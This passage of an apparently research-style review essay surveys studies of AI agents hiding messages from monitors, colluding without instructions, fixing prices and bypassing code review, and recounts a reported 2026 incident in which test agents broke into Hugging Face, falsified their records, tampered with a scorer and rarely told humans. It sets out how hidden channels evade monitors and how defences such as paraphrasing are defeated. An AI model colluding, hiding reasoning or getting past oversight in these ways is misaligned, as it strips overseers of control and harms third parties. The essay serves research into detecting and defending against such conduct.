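In a separate case study, a GPT-4 agent held inside information about a company and had instructions not to share it. It refused to give a user advice based on this information until the researchers supplied knowledge that the agent and the user shared but the overseer supposedly lacked. The agent then disguised the information and passed it on. Motwani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models of the time could not carry out advanced steganography and that monitoring combined with ordinary security would probably contain the risk.

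GPT-4 could not encrypt a message with a secret key unaided, but could by running code. Two years later, in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a computer, a small language model and a research paper on undetectable steganography, and told it to build a working system. It succeeded, including when it had to find the paper on the web or supply the small language model itself. In another test, it hid its work inside an existing program, and a copy of Opus 4.6 acting as monitor did not find it.

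These results show that the model can do the task, but there were too few trials to show how reliably. Another copy of Opus 4.6 judged whether the systems worked, and the researchers checked only the initial ones by hand. The agent was also following explicit orders. When Rippin and colleagues gave it an innocent task and planted the order in the research paper, the attempt failed.

Most tests measure whether the receiver recovers the message, which can underestimate the sender's ability. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,200 texts in which three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, tried to hide a message according to a given rule. In 168 cases, the receiving model failed to recover a message that a simple program could extract. In 706 texts, the program found the message in a pattern that the rule had not specified,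 and Gemini wrote 675 of these texts. To check for coincidences, the researchers searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none.

The models differed most in how well they read hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. On another set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku's score rose from 5 to 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. A safety test that uses a weak reader could miss a channel that a better reader, or the same reader with instructions, could use.

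A model can also return the right message without decoding it exactly. When Tailor and colleagues altered one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered version in only four. It may have been correcting what looked like a spelling mistake, as a human reader would.

### Agreeing on a code without contact

Rippin and colleagues think that building a hidden channel is no longer the main obstacle for capable agents. Two agents that have never communicated must also choose the same method, key and settings. To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers asked several Anthropic models to plan a scheme for a partner they could not contact. If m of n plans make the same choice a, the chance that two randomly selected plans agree is

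Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all the choices.

If 60 of 100 plans choose one method and 40 another, for example, two plans agree 52% of the time.

The models often chose the same general method but rarely agreed on every detail. For undetectable schemes, the estimated chance of a complete match was zero in every setting. Even if two agents had a 70% chance of agreeing on each of six details, they would agree on all six only 12% of the time. Rippin and colleagues caution that larger samples might include some matches, and the models in this experiment had no tools. A single attempt is also the hardest case for the agents, since partners that work together repeatedly can learn from their mistakes.

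*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested such repeated contact. In the main experiment, a security company's agent knows which of four network connections is malicious but has been told to keep this confidential. It summarizes a public report for a customer's agent, which then chooses a connection to block. Both agents learn whether the choice was right, and the security company's agent also sees which connection the customer's agent blocked. A monitor reads the report and each summary, and blocks any summary that seems to disclose the secret. The agents start without a code and never discuss one.

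After 60 rounds, pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor approved all the final summaries. The receiver had learned to associate small differences in wording with particular connections, while the monitor judged each summary without knowing the history. When the researchers gave the same summaries to a receiver with no memory of earlier rounds, it chose correctly only 26.2% of the time. This second receiver is in effect a sentinel, and the steganographic gap between the two receivers is about 73 percentage points.

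Other senders did worse with Sol as the receiver. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. Claude Opus 5 established a channel in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The game gave the agents a strong motive, because the team scored only when the receiver acted on the secret. In many workplaces, a leak would bring no immediate reward, and feedback would be less regular.

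An active monitor might expose such a channel. When Dineen and colleagues replaced a summary with one written about a different connection, the receiver followed the substitute in all 160 tests. An operator could similarly replay old messages and check whether the receiver's decisions change. This method has the same weakness as the warden's forged letter. Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that an overseer can no longer pose as a partner once the agents authenticate their messages.

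### Hidden messages that emerge in training

Training can produce hidden communication that nobody requested. In experiments by Mathew and colleagues in 2024, models trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, learned to hide messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) attributes the result to badly specified rewards. According to Dineen and colleagues, Mathew's group also produced collusion without retraining the agents, by having separate models rewrite the agents' instructions based on earlier results.

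*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The researchers rewarded a small model for tracking a series of coin flips and penalised it for writing "Heads" or "Tails". It learned to use other letters instead and still answered correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers forced a fixed letter into the first step, accuracy fell to about 55%, so the model was relying on its substitutes. In another task, the model learned to disguise people's names, and it also disguised names that had not appeared in training.

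The monitor in these experiments only searched for forbidden words, and a person could easily have followed the disguised reasoning. Still, an operator who trains agents to avoid suspicious language could accidentally teach them a private vocabulary.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared two tasks: hiding a known message in text that appears to be about something else, and working out a problem within such text. They trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-35B, with rewards for being accurate and inconspicuous. It learned to hide given values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate the values as it wrote, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

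One cover task, a packing puzzle whose solution involves many arbitrary choices, made hidden reasoning much easier, and the model reached 100% within about 20 steps. On a similar task, GPT-5.5 got 92% of its answers right without extra training, compared with 46% when it had no written reasoning to rely on. Schulz and colleagues warn that real agents also make many arbitrary choices, for example when they name variables in a program.

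Because of this difference, agents may be able to share a plan secretly before they can devise one secretly. A monitor that reads their reasoning as well as their messages could still notice a plan hidden in the messages, at least when the plan is too complicated for them to devise without writing anything down.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

One defense against hidden messages is to have a language model paraphrase each message before delivery. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) reports that paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden content to less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per thousand characters. At that rate, a million characters of conversation could carry about 375 characters of hidden text, or roughly 60 words. Paraphrasing did little damage to performance on algebra problems but lowered it by 8% on AlpacaEval, a test of following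 general instructions.

The schemes in those tests had not been adapted to the paraphraser. Mathew and colleagues later found that hidden messages can survive paraphrasing when training rewards the agents for getting past it. In Dineen and colleagues' game, paraphrasing the final summaries of established pairs reduced the receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. But when a paraphraser rewrote every summary from the first round onward, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate, finishing at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy. Testing a defence only on agents that have not adapted to it will therefore overestimate how well it works.

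The rewriting also introduced errors. One rewrite described logs as under active review when the report described them only as available. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of 160 rewrites kept the report's facts and began with a summary it supported, so a security team could not fully rely on the other 132.

Even an ideal paraphraser would not remove a message hidden in the meaning of a text, because it changes only the wording. Motwani and colleagues prove that the remaining capacity for hidden messages is at most the semantic entropy, the amount of free choice the sender has over what to say. For example, an agent that may carry out four independent tasks in any order can choose among 24 orders, which can encode up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, and rephrasing its report leaves the order unchanged. A monitor could change the order, but it might be unable to determine whether the order mattered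 for the work.

### How much harm one bit can do

Computer scientists have faced a similar problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let a program use confidential data without the program leaking any of it to its owner. For example, the program might hide information in the exact amount of its bill. Lampson advised removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity as far as the system's usefulness allowed.

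Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing capacity gives much less protection against agents that can choose what to leak. An ordinary faulty program might leak a random fragment of a medical record, whereas a colluding agent would send the most damaging fact, such as whether the patient has a particular disease. A limit on capacity therefore limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the agents cannot tell which damaging fact to communicate, or the remaining capacity is smaller than that fact's information content. If 1% of patients have the disease, revealing whether a patient has it conveys only 0.08 bits of information on average, so a limit of one bit per record is far too high.

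This theoretical argument concerns the worst case. Rippin and colleagues' results suggest that agents without prior contact will often fail to agree on the details they need. This protection weakens when agents interact repeatedly, as they did in Dineen and colleagues' game. The whole secret in that game was one of four connections, or two bits.

Removing the channel is safer. In Lampson's billing problem, this can be done by having the customer calculate the bill and allowing the owner only to accept or reject it. Dineen and colleagues got a similar effect by replacing the sender's summaries with the same standard reply for all four connections, which returned the receiver's performance to near chance. Standard replies can acknowledge a request, but an agent restricted to them cannot report anything its operator did not foresee.

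## Collusion that arises without instructions

In most experiments on hidden messages, researchers either told the agents to communicate secretly or rewarded them for doing so. These experiments measure what agents can do, but they don't show whether language-model agents collude when nobody asks them to, which depends heavily on the experimental setup.

### Orders, opportunities and ordinary tasks

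Agents are *instructed* when their prompt tells them to collude. In *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of peer review at a scientific conference, the prompt tells members of a collusion ring to bid as high as possible for the right to review every paper on the ring's list. This design can show how much damage a ring does, but not how likely agents are to form one. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) uses a milder prompt, which tells simulated researchers that they belong to an informal alliance of five.

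Agents have an *opportunity* when researchers add a means of colluding and let the agents decide whether to use it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, for example, agents could decline the secret tools. Collusion is *unprompted* when agents have only an ordinary task and the means of communication that normally come with it.

Researchers do not all use such terms the same way. Nakamura and colleagues call agents "unprompted" if they are given a private channel but not told to misuse it, although the channel itself gives them an opportunity to collude.

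### How Colosseum measures a coalition's effect

Colosseum, an auditing framework from Nakamura and colleagues (February 2026), treats teamwork as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls certain choices, such as which job to take, and the team's score F is the sum of several functions that each depend on some of those choices. Agents know only part of the scoring, so they talk before they choose. Each agent then chooses once, so an auditor can calculate the score for any other choice without rerunning the conversation.

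Let x* be the team's joint choice in normal operation, x̃ₛ the choices of a coalition S, and x̄₋ₛ a fixed set of baseline choices for everyone else. Collusion then means a regret, or shortfall in the team's score, of at least Δ:

F(x*) − F(x̃ₛ, x̄₋ₛ) ≥ Δ.

As an example, suppose that agents A, B and C must divide three software tickets, which earn each of them different rewards:

| | Login page | Search | Database |
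|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The best division gives the login page to C, search to A and the database to B, for a total of 19. If A and B privately agree to claim the login page and search, their joint reward rises from 9 to 14, but C is left with the database and the total falls to 15, a regret of 4.

Colosseum also calculates each agent's regret, the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If claiming a colleague's ticket carries a 6-point penalty, neither A nor B could do better by switching. C could have claimed the login page anyway for 10 − 6 = 4 points, 3 more than it got, so the coalition advantage is 3, compared with zero in the honest division.

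Two of the settings are new. In the ticket setting, each agent claims one ticket or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of claimed tickets, and falls with duplicate claims and with deductions that are larger for agents without the right skills. In the hospital setting, department agents schedule patients over a 168-hour week while a provisioner agent moves supplies. A patient who completes treatment earns 1,000 points minus the hours it took. Each missing step in an incomplete treatment subtracts 500 points, and each supply shortage subtracts 300.

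A language model, GPT-5.4, separately reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its rankings agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single human's did.

### What a private channel changed

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents without changing the prompts or hinting that the channel was for colluding. They compared the results with runs that had no private channel and with runs whose prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

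| Change from runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for the conclusion in the paper's abstract that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a secret channel. A fair coin tossed 19 times lands heads at least 11 times in about a third of attempts. Across all models, the channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The estimated increase in coalition advantage was 0.31, with an interval of −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected actions.

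Even the higher ratings are hard to interpret. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task, suggests a different one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. An operator would probably welcome this coordination. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

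Models differed considerably:

- **GPT-4.1 mini** gave the best evidence of a change in actions. Over 50 pairs of runs, the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose it for this longer test because it had scored highly in the first ten runs, which makes a chance result more likely.
- **Claude Opus 4.6** had a low coalition advantage in every setting, with or without instructions to collude.
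- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** received higher collusion ratings when it had the channel. Its messages were wordy and showed more willingness to coordinate.
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash** wrote tersely, and its rating did not change.

Larger models tended to show less collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

Some coalitions agreed on a plan and then chose tickets that did not advance it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Two instructed agents based on Kimi K2 did this in a team of six. Letting them choose first made little difference, although better tickets were available. A simple order to maximise their joint reward worked better than prompts that urged them to deceive and manipulate the others.

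Instructed colluders could try to persuade their colleagues, for example by presenting a poor ticket as a helpful suggestion. The coalition's average regret was lower with persuasion in only 13 of the 27 published combinations of model, communication network and tactic, although the researchers conclude that persuasion generally helped the coalition.

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a monitor read the private channel and reported any deal over tickets to the whole team. This cut the average coalition advantage of instructed agents from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 pairs of runs. Because the monitor was instructed to flag every private deal, it would also expose useful coordination. The other defence countered colluders' false claim that a colleague was away all week by letting every agent see the colleague's real calendar. The share that believed the lie fell from 8 in 40 to none.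 Nakamura and colleagues also recommend stricter access controls for agents that manage shared resources, and communication networks that let agents check claims with several colleagues.

### Favours that bypass review

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to unprompted collusion. Two coding agents work in one repository, and each owns files that the other cannot edit. They are told to ask a reviewer for any changes to each other's files. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer stops responding, and for the next ten tasks one agent needs a change to a file the other owns. The owner can make the edit, but this bypasses the review and does not benefit the owner.

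In five of these ten tasks, the obvious edit breaks a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative exists. Another test used code from real open-source projects and involved no absent team.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, artificial code | Tasks with a favour, real code | Favours that did harm, where harm was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 56% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42–60% | 47% | 52–70% |
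| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 88% | 43–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 89% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover two kinds of warm-up. Claude bypassed the reviewer most often on real code but nearly always found the safe edit when another team was at risk.

These favours defeat the purpose of the review, but they would not count as collusion under a definition that requires every colluder to gain. The agents may not have known about the harm either, because the tests they could see still passed.

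The researchers then tried to stop GPT-6 Luna agents from doing favours, which they did on 86% of tasks in this part of the study. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced the rate only to 61%, because owners still saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. Removing that channel reduced it to 20%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. In another comparison, keeping the reviewer available also ended them, and the share of requesting agents that completed their task rose from 54% to 93%. Much of this behaviour may therefore be a response to a broken approval process.

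The paper links its result for the shared channel to *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which it cites as evidence that agents' compliance with a procedure can change when they see what their peers do.

### Copies that find each other

Agents can also cooperate without knowing of a partner. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave the same four-question quiz to as many as 128 copies of a model. Each copy had the answers to two of the questions. The answers were random numbers, so a copy could not know the other two from training. The copies shared a wiki with no search function or list of pages, and could read a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and did not mention that the other participants were copies.

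The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies got right after reading them on a page where another copy had posted them. The average across five models rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

Copies of one model tend to think of the same page titles, so the wiki works as a Schelling point. Larger groups provide more chances of a match. Suppose each of h copies that know an answer has a probability p of posting it on the page that another copy will read. The chance of finding it there is

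1 − (1 − p)ʰ.

If each copy of a model independently has a 20% chance of starting to collude, the chance that at least one of eight copies does is 83%. Tan and colleagues predicted the rate of collusion in groups of up to 16 from the behaviour of pairs, usually to within a few percentage points. In the largest groups, most models colluded more than predicted because copies also reacted to what others had posted. Gemma, for example, posted answers more often after reading a page with many notes on it.

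The ban on sharing affected the models differently. With 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the ban but did so in 55% of cases without it. Gemma colluded in 73% of cases with the ban and 62% without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded either way.

### Price-fixing among simulated sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. In this kind of market, a Bertrand game, customers go to the cheapest seller. If five sellers pay $10 a unit, charge $15 and split 100 customers equally, each makes $100. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 takes every customer and makes $499, until the others respond.

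When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. This is the closest the experiment comes to unprompted collusion, though the agents coordinated tacitly and made no agreement. Anthropic does not report profits or the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unclear.

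Anthropic attributes the result partly to how similarly the agents behave. But similarity does not always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

The news site Futurism used the word "cartel" for a test in which the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a simulated vending machine against other models. Anthropic does not use the word for its own experiment, which was a different one. Vending Times (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the most money, so a price agreement between agents can be as unstable as one between people.

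An online report on simulated auctions, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, compares 13 models from 2025. The share of games with strong signs of illegal coordination ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. The games were rated by o3, a language model that was also one of the players.

### Trading programs that never communicate

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies simpler programs that use reinforcement learning and have no language. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, they use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The programs trade repeatedly in a simulated market on private information about an asset's value.

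Such traders can make more money if they all buy less. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares at $108 and makes $16,000. If both buy only 3,000, the price is $106 and each makes $18,000. But if one secretly bought 4,500 while the other bought 3,000, it would make $20,250, so something has to discourage each trader from buying more. Their restraint harms the market by keeping the price further from the true value.

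Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two mechanisms they identified. In one, the threat of punishment deters aggressive trading. For example, a suspicious price movement causes all the traders to trade aggressively for a while. This mechanism works only if prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large.

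The other mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", works without threats. All the programs learn in the same biased way and become too cautious. For example, a program that happens to lose money on a few large trades may stop making them too soon, and so may its rivals. This shared caution can persist even in efficient markets.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper rules out. The objection to the word is reasonable, since the programs would not meet a definition that requires deliberate cooperation, but it does not show that the market is unharmed. The Wharton results concern programs that learn from millions of trials or fewer, and do not establish how language-model agents would trade.

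Language models respond to their instructions as well as to profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 pricing agents that quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording raised or lowered those prices. In a simulated auction, regulatory oversight reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

### The turf war was not collusion

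In a separate experiment in Anthropic's August article, three copies of a Claude model came into conflict. Each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and they did not initially know about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

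Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to intervene.

Even when agents reached a truce, they could leave their users out of the decision. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their original instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The users' instructions were incompatible, so at least two could not be carried out, but the agents decided which two without asking anyone.

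### Whether staged settings invite the behaviour

TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, who called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Sehgal meant this as a warning to companies, but it also suggests that such experiments produce the behaviour their design encourages. Giving agents a private channel encourages them to talk privately, and telling them to maximise profit gives them a reason to fix prices.

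The results partly support this objection. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models' behaviour changed clearly only when the models were told to collude. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the rate of favours fell from 86% to 43% when owners had eight turns per task instead of 15, and to zero when they had four. No single figure can therefore describe how often agents collude without instructions.

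Researchers have tried to make their settings less suggestive. Nakamura and colleagues described the private channel in the same neutral terms as the public one. Tan and colleagues explicitly banned the behaviour they were testing for, and several models did it anyway. The coding agents had no shared reward, and nothing they could read used the benchmark's terminology. Anthropic says its turf-war experiment was inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It expects agents outside the laboratory to act less alike because their backgrounds will differ.

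Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Vending Times that it is unclear whether the models know they are in an experiment. Nakamura and colleagues used realistic, interactive tasks to make recognition less likely but did not measure whether it occurred. Recognition could bias the results in either direction, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual or treat price-fixing as a harmless move in a game.

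Real incidents show that agents sometimes cooperate against their developers' wishes even when no experimenter has arranged the situation. In May and June 2026, AI agents made about 17,000 edits to DSEwiki, part of a German public wiki. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to help each other with their tasks. Tan and colleagues modelled their quiz on DSEwiki. The July attack on Hugging Face is another example. These incidents don't show how often agents cooperate this way, because nobody reports the deployments in which agents had the same chance and ignored it.

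## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what the agents did and how its security failed. Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own report the same day. That report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on how the agents reasoned and worked together.

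About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares alone do not show which model was more likely to join, since OpenAI may have launched far more agents with the internal model.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task identifies a security flaw in a program, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

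Many of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that many of them shared. The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see traces of the others and leave notes for them in folder names.

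Earlier agents had used the store in a similar way. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. In June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

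### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main message board by posting a request for ideas in the rebuilt store. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

The agents soon learned to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. They spent days trying to get past the check they expected by replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with the scorer and falsifying their own records.

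They partly succeeded in falsifying records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contain false entries, though all of these appear to be small tests. The investigators found no case before 14 July in which an agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it.

Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says they eventually ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

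The attack was already declining when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process stopped them but do not know which one.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent, which others usually called PHASEONE, thought there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work.

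PHASEONE sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% at first and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. Even so, shutting it down would have left most of the board's assignments in place.

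The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could own a piece of work, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. Agents followed the rules sensibly in many cases, but not all. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

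Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, to find out whether the system would replace a crashed target program, an agent had to crash its own target, which would probably leave it unable to finish its task. PHASEONE assigned several long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

One message told a volunteer to proceed only if it would "accept permadeath". Another agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer replied that the results would save "hundreds" and added "please honor commit". The agent then decided to go through with the experiment, but the investigators could not confirm that it did. In a different experiment, an agent tried to force its own system to restart and never posted again.

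Any of these agents that crashed before submitting the calculated flag lost the pass it would have earned them. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to hold it against them.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached. For instance, one agent left behind a program that reported part of the scorer's command to the board after the agent had finished. But the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators cannot say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

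### Reasons and doubts

The investigators had an AI system review the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour on 11 July and classify their stated reasons for joining. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
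| To obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To get a target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. The low figure for helping others also covers only the decision to join. Elsewhere, agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing.

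Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another dismissed the problem, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

A few agents held back. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. The peer that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and the agent obeyed.

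Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and none of those agents told anyone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another saw no user to notify, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to report a problem, so the result does not show whether they would have used one.

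### Whether this was collusion

The coalition is the hardest of the four parts of an attack model to specify here, because any agent that found the board could join, and the membership changed by the hour. Neither OpenAI nor the agents could have listed the members in advance.

The channel was unsanctioned but mostly readable. The agents wrote messages in a dense English shorthand; one request, for example, ended "SEEK_IDEA". Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 5,900 files, and the investigators reassembled 4,489 of them. Only 28 were in a common format for encrypted data. The agents did not need hidden codes, since nobody was stopping them from writing openly and they rarely reasoned about avoiding human attention.

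On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A monitor could still have read the messages but could no longer have impersonated those agents.

The gain from colluding was unusual because the agents had no joint score. Each was trying to pass its own test, but a shared method of cheating would have helped them all. OpenAI could record both the agents' messages and their written reasoning, but its automated reasoning monitors were not running on these tests.

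The main objection to the word "collusion" is that OpenAI had trained these models to work together. It trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities, using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised channels, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, became more common over one of the model's training runs.

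An agent with this history might treat an assignment on the board as a legitimate instruction. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, calling the message an "authorization". An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training might explain such behaviour, but this question was outside the scope of their investigation.

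Training can explain why the agents were willing to cooperate, but it does not excuse their cooperation. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, and they falsified records to get past a scorer they believed was watching. The roughly 700 attackers therefore colluded, if collusion means deliberate cooperation that harms others. Most of the other 500 or so colluded in a weaker sense, because the test was meant to measure what each agent could do alone, and working together defeated that purpose even when the solutions were honest.

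The term *secret* collusion fits less exactly, because the agents disguised their conduct from the scorer and evaded automated security checks but left their plans on a board that OpenAI's staff could read. Contrary to Rose and colleagues' observation that no agent ended up worse off, some of the volunteers lost their chance to finish the test.

### How OpenAI found out

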